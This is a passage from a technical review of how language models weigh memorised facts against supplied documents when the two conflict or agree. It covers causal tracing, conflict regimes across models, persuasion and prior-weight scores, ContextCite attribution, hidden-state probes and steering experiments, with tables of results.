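| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Yes | Milan, 0.95 |
| Milan became well-known since 1634. | No | Stockholm, 0.67 |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | No | Stockholm, 0.64 |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634. | No | Stockholm, 0.51 |

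ATLAS answered "Milan" whenever the passage named Sweden, even when the passage said nothing about a capital. These are only five sentences, so Farahani and Johansson went on to a systematic test with facts that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a passage. They adapted Meng and colleagues' method, a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. As the outcome they used

$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{false answer in the passage})}{P(\text{true answer})}$$

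and compared a run with the true passage to a run with the false one. The difference in $Y$ is the total effect of the change. The indirect effect of a set of internal vectors is the change in $Y$ from patching them into the run with the true passage. With invented numbers, suppose $Y$ is −4 with the true passage and 3 with the false one, a total effect of 7. If inserting the vectors for "Milan" alone raises $Y$ from −4 to 1, their indirect effect is 5, and they carry most of the change.

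In this test, the tokens of the false answer had by far the largest indirect effects. Other tokens, including the subject's name, had effects near zero. ATLAS generally followed the false passage, even though it had memorised the true answer.

In a second test, Farahani and Johansson kept the false answer in the passage and added noise either to the subject's name or to the words that state the relation, such as "capital". They then restored the original vectors. Both groups of words had similar effects on whether ATLAS followed the passage. Farahani and Johansson infer that the model first uses these words to assess the passage's relevance, mainly in the early layers, and then copies the answer. On this account, a word can affect whether ATLAS follows the passage without supplying the answer.

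The two findings about the subject's name can both be true. Jin and colleagues blocked attention from the final position in the middle and late layers, so they measured what that position took directly from "France". Farahani and Johansson disturbed the name at the input, which also changed the representations of other words that drew on it. The same word could help a model match a passage to the right country and later supply the memorised capital. A single attention weight on the word wouldn't distinguish these uses.

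The ATLAS results also complicate the idea that feed-forward layers supply memorised knowledge and attention supplies information from the passage. When Farahani and Johansson prevented feed-forward layers in the middle of the encoder from responding to the restored vectors, the false answer's tokens lost much of their effect. Blocking attention in the same way had a smaller effect. They suggest that the feed-forward layers convert the copied words into a form that the decoder can use. Activity in a feed-forward layer therefore doesn't by itself show that the answer came from memory.

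Farahani and Johansson warn that ATLAS may not represent ordinary language models that receive documents in the prompt. ATLAS was trained with passages of varying quality, which encouraged it to learn when to copy from a passage and when to answer from memory.

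## Conditions under which memory outweighs the source

ATLAS generally followed a false passage, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its memorised answer 31% of the time when a passage contradicted it. Results differ even more between two studies compared in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time in the study by Longpre and colleagues, but only about 4% of the time in a later one. Jeripity Venkata argues that these results don't contradict each other, because the researchers put their models in different situations.

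Nearly all the evidence on this question is behavioural. Researchers changed the prompt and recorded answers or answer probabilities, so the results show when memory outweighs the source but not what the model's attention maps looked like.

### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata distinguishes three situations, called regimes, and claims a different main predictor for each.

- **Single-source updating.** The model receives one document and a question. What matters most is the quality of the document, especially its coherence.
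- **Competitive integration.** The model's own answer and a conflicting document are both explicitly in play, for example because the model has just given its answer. What matters most is how firmly the model has memorised the fact.
- **Task-appropriate selection.** The instructions state which source the model should use, and they matter more than anything else.

The experiments used 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset of questions about named people and works, and five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions were divided into three equal groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, a proxy for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Each model answered first without a document, then again after being given a single sentence that stated a false answer.

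For competitive integration, the prompt contained the model's first answer as its earlier turn in a conversation, followed by a message that a new source disagreed. For task-appropriate selection, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use either only the document or only the model's knowledge. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The last column combines the rates for the three page-view groups.

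| Model | Sentence alone, least viewed | Sentence alone, most viewed | After own answer, least viewed | After own answer, most viewed | Told to use own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 63 |
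| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 41 |

When given the sentence alone, four of the models followed it almost regardless of how well known the fact was. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which did not follow the sentence in over a quarter of cases when the fact was well known. Jeripity Venkata inspected 60 cases in which Llama did not follow the sentence. Most were on questions that Llama had answered correctly without a document, so its memorised knowledge seems to have competed with the sentence even though the model wasn't prompted to recall it. In a minority of the cases, the false answer was absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

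Llama's results suggest that the boundary between the first two situations depends on the model. The claim about coherence has less support than the rest of the framework because every sentence in the experiment was of the same simple kind. Jeripity Venkata infers the importance of coherence from older studies and acknowledges that the experiment didn't test it. The study used only the models' output text, so it contains no measurement of attention.

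### Coherent passages and real documents

The main older study is *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues. To build the dataset that later researchers call ConflictQA, they asked eight models questions without any source and had each model write out the background to its answer. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. Another model checked that each text supported its answer. Finally, they dropped the questions on which a model changed its answer when shown its own background text, so that only firmly held answers remained.

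The models chose between the memorised answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". Xie and colleagues summarised the choices with the memorisation ratio

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

where $f_m$ is how often the model gave the memorised answer and $f_c$ is how often it gave the opposing one. They recorded only answers and did not measure attention.

Models often answered from memory when the opposing passage was made by swapping one name for another. In one example, the altered text named London as the capital of the United States but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Passages written from scratch overrode memory far more often. With two such passages in the prompt, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was between 1.7% and 15.8%, depending on the model. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, it ranged from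 2.6% to 44.9%, so models sometimes answer from memory even when the opposing passage is coherent.

The two kinds of passage differed in more than coherence. One of the written passages claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. It repeats the name, cites a French government website and mentions a royal palace. Any of these details might have made it more persuasive than a text with one name changed.

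In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models genuine documents containing the right answers to questions the models had got wrong from memory. Experiments usually do the opposite, contradicting a true memory with a false passage. The researchers used six question-answering datasets and mainly tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The models kept their memorised answer in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama-2-7B gave the document's answer 77.0% of the time and a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time. The main experiments did not measure attention.

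These results fit the prediction that models follow a single coherent document. But the model had probably also memorised the facts less well, because the experiment kept only questions that it had answered incorrectly. In one of Jeripity Venkata's tests, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence in 83.0% of cases where its own answer had been wrong, but in 56.6% where it had been right. So some of the difference between Kortukov's results and those of Longpre and colleagues may come from how well the models had memorised the facts rather than from the use of real documents.

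Documents a search engine finds are also less tidy than either of these experiments suggests. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and retrieved paragraphs about them from the web. Crowd workers judged whether each of the 5,490 paragraphs in the resulting dataset, DRUID, was relevant and which side it supported. Half of the paragraphs took no clear side or didn't contain enough information to settle the claim.

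Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with ConflictQA and CounterFact. In CounterFact, 97.4% of the passages that supported a claim conflicted with Llama-3.1-8B's unaided answers, while such conflicts were less common in DRUID. These comparisons use annotations of the texts and the models' answers, not attention weights. Hagström and colleagues also found that no single property of a real passage, such as its length or how predictable its wording was to the model, indicated whether the model would fail to use it. The passage's source was more informative. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, adds that models made more use of passages from fact-checking sites, which she attributes to their direct and assertive language.

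This casts some doubt on the claim that coherence is the main predictor when there is only one document. Coherence may distinguish a crudely edited passage from a fluent one but predict little among paragraphs that people wrote for ordinary readers.

Irrelevant passages can keep a model from answering from memory even though they don't contain the answer to the question. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage, it chose its memorised answer 9.8% of the time and "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama-2-7B chose its memorised answer 6.3% of the time and an answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. A model that doesn't answer from memory may therefore still be using its source poorly.

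### Firmly memorised facts

The effect of popularity was clearest when the models Jeripity Venkata tested had already committed to an answer. Each unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds that a model would follow the false sentence by 31 to 40%. The effect was small for Gemini and disappeared in some analyses. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases, so its low rates in the table partly reflect hedging rather than memory. The pattern was robust for the other three models and agrees with Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's finding that Pythia kept to the capital it had memorised more often for frequently mentioned countries.

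Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed separate scores for the passage and the fact. The persuasion score of a context $c$ for a question $q$ about some entity is

$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c,q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

where $p(a \mid c,q)$ is the probability of answer $a$ after that context, and $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability of $a$ averaged over all contexts. The score is 0 if the context leaves the answer probabilities at their average and grows as it moves them away. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score over contexts,

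$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)$$

and measures how easily contexts in general can change the model's answer.

Suppose that over many contexts, mostly about other buildings, a model gives "Paris" an average probability of 0.97 and "Rome" 0.03. A passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome changes these to 0.20 and 0.80. Its persuasion score is $0.20\log(0.20/0.97) + 0.80\log(0.80/0.03) = 2.31$. A passage that puts the tower in Paris changes them to 0.99 and 0.01 and scores only 0.009. A passage that has no influence on the model would also score about 0, so a low score doesn't distinguish it from a passage that agrees with memory.

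Du and colleagues calculated the scores for six Pythia models, using 122 kinds of fact. For each kind they took 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, and wrote 600 short contexts. They used the models' next-token probabilities and did not measure attention. Contexts that mentioned the entity were significantly more persuasive than those that didn't for 95 to 100% of open questions, depending on the model. In the one model they examined more closely, questions about familiar entities had lower susceptibility scores.

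The persuasion score counts movement in the model's answer probabilities in any direction, including away from the context's own answer, so a high score doesn't mean that the model adopted that answer. In a check on Pythia-6.9b, contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher scores than those that failed for only 59% of open questions and 34% of yes-or-no questions. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore introduced a targeted score that measures how far a context moves the probabilities towards a chosen answer.

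A fact's popularity may not be the best measure of how strongly a model resists updating it. Augenstein summarises work on DynamicQA, a dataset that includes facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Models updated these facts less readily than fixed ones, and a fact's changeability predicted resistance better than its popularity did. This is surprising because a current document is most useful for facts that change. The result is based on changes in the models' output, not on attention.

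Jeripity Venkata tested a similar idea on PopQA by counting the revisions to each entity's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The revision counts were not predictive, but page views were. PopQA mostly contains stable facts, such as who directed a film, so revision counts may reflect editors' activity more than changes in the facts.

### When the memorised answer is also in the prompt

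In the conversation test, the prompt includes the model's earlier answer, so if GPT-5.5 repeats that answer, it could come from the weights or from attention heads that copy the earlier turn. The advantage of well-known facts suggests that memory contributes, since a model could copy an obscure name just as easily. But the drop in following the document doesn't measure memory alone.

The form of the reminder also mattered. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the user's message mentioned the model's previous answer, but 84.0% of the time when the prompt presented that answer as the model's own turn. DeepSeek's rate fell from 80.2% to 53.4%, while Llama 4 Maverick's barely changed, from 70.0% to 72.5%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a reminder within a single message may not create real competition in some models.

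The same ambiguity arises when passages disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats conflict between passages as separate from conflict between a passage and memory. Jeripity Venkata counts conflict between passages as competitive integration because one passage usually supports the memorised answer. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, adding such a passage had a large effect. The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA for different mixtures of passages.

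| Model | None for memory, two against | One for, two against | One for, one against | Two for, two against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% |

Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. But with one passage for each side, a reader with no memory of the fact would choose each about half the time. ChatGPT's 43.0% is below that, so the jump from 3.7% need not show any preference for memory. GPT-4's figures are better evidence of such a preference, particularly because its ratio reached about 80% for the most popular questions. However, the model had generated the supporting passage itself, and the wording may have made the passage more convincing.

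The order of the passages could matter as much as their content. Llama-2-7B had a memorisation ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage came first. For GPT-4, the order made almost no difference.

A document that mentions the memorised answer can lead a model to repeat it, even when the document supports a different answer. One document used by Kortukov and colleagues states that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model that had answered "Beyoncé" from memory when asked for the main performer might give the same answer again after reading it. In Llama-2-7B, the memorised answer appeared in the document in 32 to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, compared with 5 to 28% of all cases.

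They tested this by changing the prompt. Blanking the first token of the memorised answer wherever it appeared in the document lowered the share of retained answers by up to 1.8 percentage points. Some models still gave the wrong answer, or switched to another wrong one, so poor reading probably explains part of the problem. In the opposite test, they added the memorised answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". This raised Llama-2-7B's share of retained answers from 1.4% to 12.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 0.4% to 12.0% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Adding any plausible wrong name might have misled the model to some extent, but the model clearly could output the memorised name without support for it in the document.

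### What the prompt asks for

Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. When told to use only the document, all five models gave its false answer in essentially every response that matched either the document or the model's memory. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 5 times out of 100. DeepSeek still gave it 63 times, so a relevant memory and an instruction to use it weren't enough to make every model favour memory over the document.

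The published summary gives somewhat higher rates, from 6.1% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for DeepSeek, because it leaves out answers that matched neither source. About half of Gemini's answers matched neither, so its low rate of 6 in 100 shows that it could avoid the document's answer, but not that it usually returned to its own earlier one.

Even when told to answer from memory, Llama and DeepSeek followed the document more often on less well-known facts. Llama followed it on 55.9% of the least viewed questions and 27.3% of the most viewed ones, and DeepSeek on 76.5% and 39.4%. Xie and colleagues gave their models the opposite instruction, to answer from the passage, but the models still often ignored passages with a swapped name.

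### How much weight models give their prior

The studies so far mostly count which answer wins. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, instead estimate how much of a model's earlier preference survives when evidence arrives. Let $q$ be the probabilities the model gives to answers without evidence, and $p$ the probabilities after evidence that proposes answer $v$. For any other answer $y$, they model the change as

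$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

where $\phi$ is the push that the evidence gives to $v$ over $y$, and $w$ is the weight of the prior. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule has $w = 1$, because evidence adds to the prior log-odds without shrinking them. If $w$ is below 1, the model discounts its earlier preference in addition to taking the evidence into account.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" log-odds of 4 over "Rome", a probability of 0.98 if these are the only answers, and a passage lowers the log-odds by 3. With $w = 1$, the log-odds fall to 1 and "Paris" has a probability of 0.73. With $w = 0.4$, the initial log-odds are only 1.6, so the passage lowers them to −1.4 and "Rome" becomes the more likely answer, leaving "Paris" with a probability of 0.20.

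Kawada and Kellis estimated the weight from multi-step arithmetic problems, whose true answers they could compute exactly. They recorded the probability a model assigned to various wrong answers, then presented one of those answers as a calculator's output or a user's statement. They compared the log-odds of the presented answer over the true one before and after presenting it, and the weight is the slope relating the final log-odds to the initial log-odds. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. When they fitted the two kinds of report separately, it was 0.00 to 0.44 for tool outputs and 0.30 to 0.85 for user statements.

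A weight of 0.4 means that a given difference in prior log-odds has 40% of its original effect once the evidence is present. It does not mean that memory supplies 40% of an answer or wins 40% of the time. Depending on how strongly the evidence favours its own answer, the prior could still win or become irrelevant. Prior preferences still mattered in these experiments. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time when someone else proposed it, but accepted comparable wrong values only 6.4% of the time.

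The formula is an approximation, since evidence for one value also changed the relative standing of the others. The estimates concern calculations, not memorised facts, though the weight $w$ was similar, at 0.13 to 0.69, across tests that included word problems, logical constraints and physics. The study estimates $w$ from answer probabilities without using attention weights, though other parts of the study intervene inside the models.

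If the same formula held for facts, it would suggest another reading of the three regimes, in which the flat results for a single document might reflect a strong push rather than certainty no longer mattering. With $w = 0.4$, a push of 3 towards "Rome" would leave a weakly held "Paris" (prior log-odds of 1) with a probability of 0.07 and a firmly held one (log-odds of 4) with 0.20, so firmness would matter. A push of 10 would leave both below 0.001, and the model would appear to follow the passage in either case. Nobody has tested this on the five models in Jeripity Venkata's study.

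### Open-ended answers

Most of these experiments force a choice between two answers. An earlier paper, *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2024), looked at longer answers in which a model can combine context and memory. It is the origin of the often-repeated estimate that about 70% of an answer comes from the context and 30% from memory. Newer models have since replaced the ones it covers, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

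Tao and colleagues split 200 Wikipedia articles into sentences that each contained a single fact. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences and asked them to write about the topic. They then split each answer in the same way and tested automatically whether the supplied sentences entailed each new one. Sentences that passed counted as contextual and the rest as parametric. On average, 44% of an answer was parametric with 10 supplied sentences and 33% with 50. The smallest model, Phi-3, still produced slightly more parametric than contextual content with 50 sentences.

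With longer contexts, the answers drew mostly on the first sentences supplied. Tao and colleagues call this selective attention, but they compared texts and did not measure attention weights.

The 70% figure, like the similar rule in *Lost-in-the-Later*, measures overlap with the context rather than reliance on it. Overlap and reliance could differ greatly here, because Tao and colleagues had checked that a model's output without any context already resembled the 50 sentences.

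## Testing reliance when the source and memory agree

Researchers give a model passages that contradict what it has memorised, because the answer then shows whether it came from the passage or from memory. In ordinary use the two will often agree, as with an accurate passage about the Eiffel Tower, and then neither the answer nor an attention map shows which one "Paris" came from.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough without the other. "Paris" may be overdetermined here, which makes the obvious test, removing the passage, misleading. If the model still answers "Paris", the passage was not necessary, but the model may have used it all the same. At least three computations fit the result:

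- The model copies "Paris" from the passage and turns to memory only when there is nothing to copy. GPT-2 XL seemed to do something like this in Jin and colleagues' experiment when the prompt contained a true sentence about the capital.
- The model recalls "Paris" and makes no use of the passage.
- Both add to the answer's logit. If memory adds 5, the passage adds 3 and the best rival stays at 1, "Paris" leads by 7 with the passage and by 4 without it.

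*The Attribution Blind Spot*, by Yu and colleagues, describes the general problem. Suppose one model reads its answers from the passage and another recalls them from memory. If both would produce the same records of questions, passages and answers with the same probabilities, no statistic of those records alone can distinguish them. A test needs something more, such as a changed passage or a change inside the model.

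### The four-prompt test

The simplest test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to ask the same question with the agreeing passage, with no passage, with the passage edited to say Rome, and with an unrelated passage. The unrelated passage is a control, because any added text can disturb recall. The table lists the most useful patterns of answers, where "other" means anything except Paris or Rome.

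| Agreeing passage | No passage | Edited passage | Unrelated passage | What one may conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | Other | Rome | Other | The passage was necessary, and the city it named determined the answer |
| Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris | Memory was enough, and it outweighed the passage when they disagreed |
| Paris | Paris | Rome | Paris | Memory was enough, but the model follows the passage when the two disagree |
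| Paris | Paris | Rome | Other | Memory was enough only without distracting text, so the passage may have been necessary in a prompt that contained some text |
| Paris | Other | Paris | Other | Something in the passage was necessary, but not the name of the city |

The last pattern could occur if the passage mentions the Seine, because that mention could help the model recall Paris even after the city's name is changed. Only the first pattern is good evidence that the model took "Paris" from the passage's statement. The second gives little reason to credit the passage, although the passage may have made "Paris" more probable.

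Yu and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on the 113 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered from memory. Besides the agreeing and conflicting passages described earlier, they used four other kinds of passage, including one that scrambled the words of the conflicting passage and one that gave evidence for both answers.

| Passage | Memorised answer | Substitute answer | Other |
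| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Conflicting | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Conflicting, paraphrased | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Conflicting, scrambled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated, same length | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Evidence for both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

These totals don't show which pattern each question followed, but they do set a minimum. For at least 58 of the 113 questions, the model must have given the memorised answer with the agreeing and unrelated passages and the substitute answer with the conflicting one. At least about half the questions therefore fit the third pattern, where removing the passage leaves the answer unchanged but editing it changes the answer.

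The scrambled passage produced half as many substitute answers as the intact one. Some of the model's tendency to follow an edited passage may therefore come from seeing a name among related words rather than from understanding the sentence that contains it. It is unclear why the model gave the substitute answer eight times with an unrelated passage. With so few questions, small differences mean little. For example, the 3.5-point gap in memorised answers between the original and paraphrased conflicts is a difference of four questions.

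The third pattern still doesn't show where the original "Paris" came from. One model might always copy the city from a relevant passage. Another might recall the city first, compare it with the passage, and copy from the passage only if they differ. Both would answer Paris, Paris, Rome and Paris to the four prompts, even though the first model copies its answer from the agreeing passage and the second recalls it from memory.

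Both models rely on the passage in the sense that their answer would change if the passage changed. Editing the passage can show whether a model will follow a corrected document, but not whether it took its original answer from the passage, because a conflict between the passage and the model's memory may trigger a process that doesn't occur when the two agree.

### Entity substitution

The passage edited to say Rome is an example of entity substitution, which Longpre and colleagues used to create knowledge conflicts. Yu and colleagues adapted their data, and in that version the test has four steps:

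1. Choose a question whose answer is a name, along with a passage that supports it.
2. Ask the question without the passage, and keep it only if the model gives that name from memory.
3. Replace the name in the passage with an incompatible one, changing as little else as possible.
4. Ask the question with the edited passage, and record whether the model gives the old name, the new name or something else.

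The test takes two runs per question, plus the work of editing the text, and anyone can apply it to a model available only through a website. It suits names better than explanations or opinions, which have no single phrase to replace. A swap may leave clues to the old answer in the rest of the text, such as the Washington Monument in Xie and colleagues' example. The test then makes memory look stronger than it would with a coherent document.

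A model's substitution rate depends heavily on the dataset. The same Llama model kept its memorised answer for 31.0% of the 113 questions above, but for only 5.5% (43 of 779) when Yu and colleagues used pairs of passages from ConflictQA.

Counting answers also misses changes too small to alter the model's choice. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate a margin, the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the memorised one. It resembles the log ratio that Farahani and Johansson used, but adjusts for length so that long names aren't at a disadvantage. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.3 and "Paris" 0.6, and each is a single token, the margin is $\log(0.3/0.6) = -0.69$. If a second edit raises "Rome" to 0.4 and lowers "Paris" to 0.5, the answer is still "Paris", but the margin rises to −0.22 because the passage had an effect.

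### Removing random sentences with ContextCite

A user with a long document wants to know which sentences mattered, and writing a conflicting version of each would take too long. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate this by deleting many random sets of sentences:

1. Split the context into sentences and keep the model's original response fixed.
2. Choose a random subset of the sentences and delete the others. Every subset is equally likely.
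3. Calculate the probability that the model would give the original response from what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the sentences present.

Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original response. The fitted model is

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

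where $d$ is the number of sentences and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The left side converts a probability, which can't leave the range from 0 to 1, into a number of any size, which suits a linear model better. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets most of them to zero.

The penalty works because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs with random deletions were enough to fit the model, whereas deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs. The method needs the probability of a fixed response, so it won't work with a service that returns only text.

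Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring the drop in the response's log-probability. They ran Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on news summarisation and two question-answering datasets. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including summed attention, which did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi. In a separate test, they planted instructions in the context that took over the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text highest more than 95% of the time.

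Using random subsets of sentences also detects reliance on a fact that the document repeats, which deleting one sentence at a time can miss. Suppose two sentences both say that the tower is in Paris and the model has no memory of the fact. Let the left side of the formula be 4 if either sentence is present and −4 if both are absent. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both would score zero. With random subsets, the average is 4 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is absent, and the same holds for the second. An ordinary linear fit therefore gives each sentence a weight of 4, although it predicts −2 instead of −4 when both are absent.

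The method can't separate out memory in this way, because no deletion removes it. In the invented Eiffel Tower example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 without the passage and 0.99 with it. On the formula's scale these are 3.48 and 4.60, so a passage treated as one unit gets a weight of about 1.1. If the probability without the passage had been 0.02 instead, the weight would be about 8.5. Yet the passage might have supplied the word in the same way in both cases.

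Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method not to attribute a statement to any part of the context when the statement comes from the model's training. That is reasonable if the model ignored the context, but a low score may also mean that the model used the context and could have produced the same statement without it. A high score is easier to interpret, because removing the sentence made the response less probable.

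### Probes of hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input and predicts some property of what the model is doing. In principle, a probe could detect whether the model read an answer from the passage or recalled it from memory when the two agree, without an edited passage. But it needs labelled training examples, and nobody knows the right labels for those cases.

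In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer avoid this problem by training on prompts that leave the model only one source. They take passages from Wikipedia, pick out names in them, and end each passage with a cue for the model to complete, such as "The country is called". If the model can recall a name without the passage, they have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove that name, so a correct completion has to come from memory. If the model can't recall the name, they leave it in and remove a different one, so that a missing name alone doesn't reveal the label.

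They then record the vector $h_\ell$ from each layer as the model produces its first token. Their main probe is

$$p = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Big)$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The probe learns the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, which sum to 1, together with $w$ and $b$. It put most weight on the middle and upper-middle layers.

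On new passages, the probe's F1 score was between 0.91 and 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording of the passages accounts for some of the probe's performance but not most of it. The probe also correctly classified between 92% and nearly 100% of examples from SQuAD, where answers came from a passage, and WebQuestions, which had no passages. A probe that detected only whether a passage was present could do well on that comparison, so Brink and colleagues also paired known facts with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92% of those answers to memory.

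A harder test used passages that contained the right answer in an unrelated context. Performance fell to 0.724 for the linear probe and to 0.541, close to guessing, for a more complex one. The probes had evidently learned partly to detect whether the answer appears somewhere in the prompt. But Brink and colleagues hadn't checked that the passages were irrelevant, so some of the probes' apparent errors could be correct.

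When either memory or the passage alone was enough to answer the question, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly use the passage when both are available. This result is the most direct evidence here about agreement, and it counts against the idea that the probe detects only whether the model has memorised a fact. But the probe has to choose one label even if both sources contributed, and none of its training examples had the answer available from both. The answer also appears in the passage in all such cases, and the previous test showed that this can sway the probe. The figure therefore suggests that models favour the passage, but it does not measure how often they use it.

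The method requires access to the model's internal vectors and a new probe for each model. Brink and colleagues trained their probes on roughly 16,000 to 17,000 examples. Once a probe is trained, classifying an answer takes almost no extra computation. The method works best when a single name marks the answer, and less well in open-ended text where none does.

Brink and colleagues also tested their probe on conflicts, which were absent from its training data. On Llama it scored 0.771, compared with 0.640 for an earlier probe trained on conflicts. This suggests that training without conflicts doesn't hurt a probe's performance on them. It doesn't show that conflict-free data caused the improvement, because the new probe also reads a different token and combines all layers.

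### Predicting the model's choice and changing it

Yu and colleagues look at internal vectors in another way, by comparing two runs on the same question. One run has the agreeing passage and the other has the conflicting passage. At the last position that the two prompts share, they subtract the vectors in each layer:

$$\delta_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{conflict}} - h_\ell^{\text{agree}}$$

They summarise the difference by its length, $\|\delta_\ell\|$, and by a signed score they call latent trajectory shift. The score is $\delta_\ell \cdot v_\ell$, where $v_\ell$ is the direction along which the differences vary most across a set of training questions. If $v_\ell$ is (1, 0), the differences (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5, but their signed scores are 3 and −3.

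The researchers then asked how well these and other measures predict whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows the conflicting passage. They used 112 cases in which the model made a clear choice, 75 for the passage and 37 for memory.

| Measure | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Signed score | 0.593 |
| Signed score, with training on the choices | 0.626 |
| ContextCite | 0.868 |
| Length of the difference | 0.960 |
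| Margin between the two answers | 0.992 |

The margin does best because it compares the scores of the answers the model chooses between. The length of the difference is a more interesting result, and it also did well on ConflictQA, with an AUC of about 0.98 for both Llama and Qwen. But it has limited practical use, because calculating it requires running the model on the conflicting passage, and then one could just look at the answer. ContextCite's 0.868 likewise measures how well it predicts choices under conflict, so it doesn't validate ContextCite's scores when the passage and memory agree.

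In another experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the conflicting prompt fixed and tried to change the model's choice by adding a vector to its internal states. They compared several vectors of equal size on 110 questions where Llama had kept its memorised answer. A radial change alters the size of the state without using the learned direction $v_\ell$. The answer gradient is the direction that most directly raises one answer's logit over the other's. The last two columns show how well each vector preserved the model's behaviour on prompts without a conflict.

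| Vector added | Shift in margin | Answers switched to the passage | Correct with an agreeing passage | Unchanged without a passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction | 0.412 | 24 | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Radial change, with the learned direction's sign | 0.365 | 18 | 78.4% | 71.2% |
| Radial change, no sign | 0.005 | 0 | 70.1% | 65.0% |
| Answer gradient | 0.185 | 12 | 90.2% | 89.5% |
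| Random direction | 0.008 | 0 | 97.1% | 96.0% |

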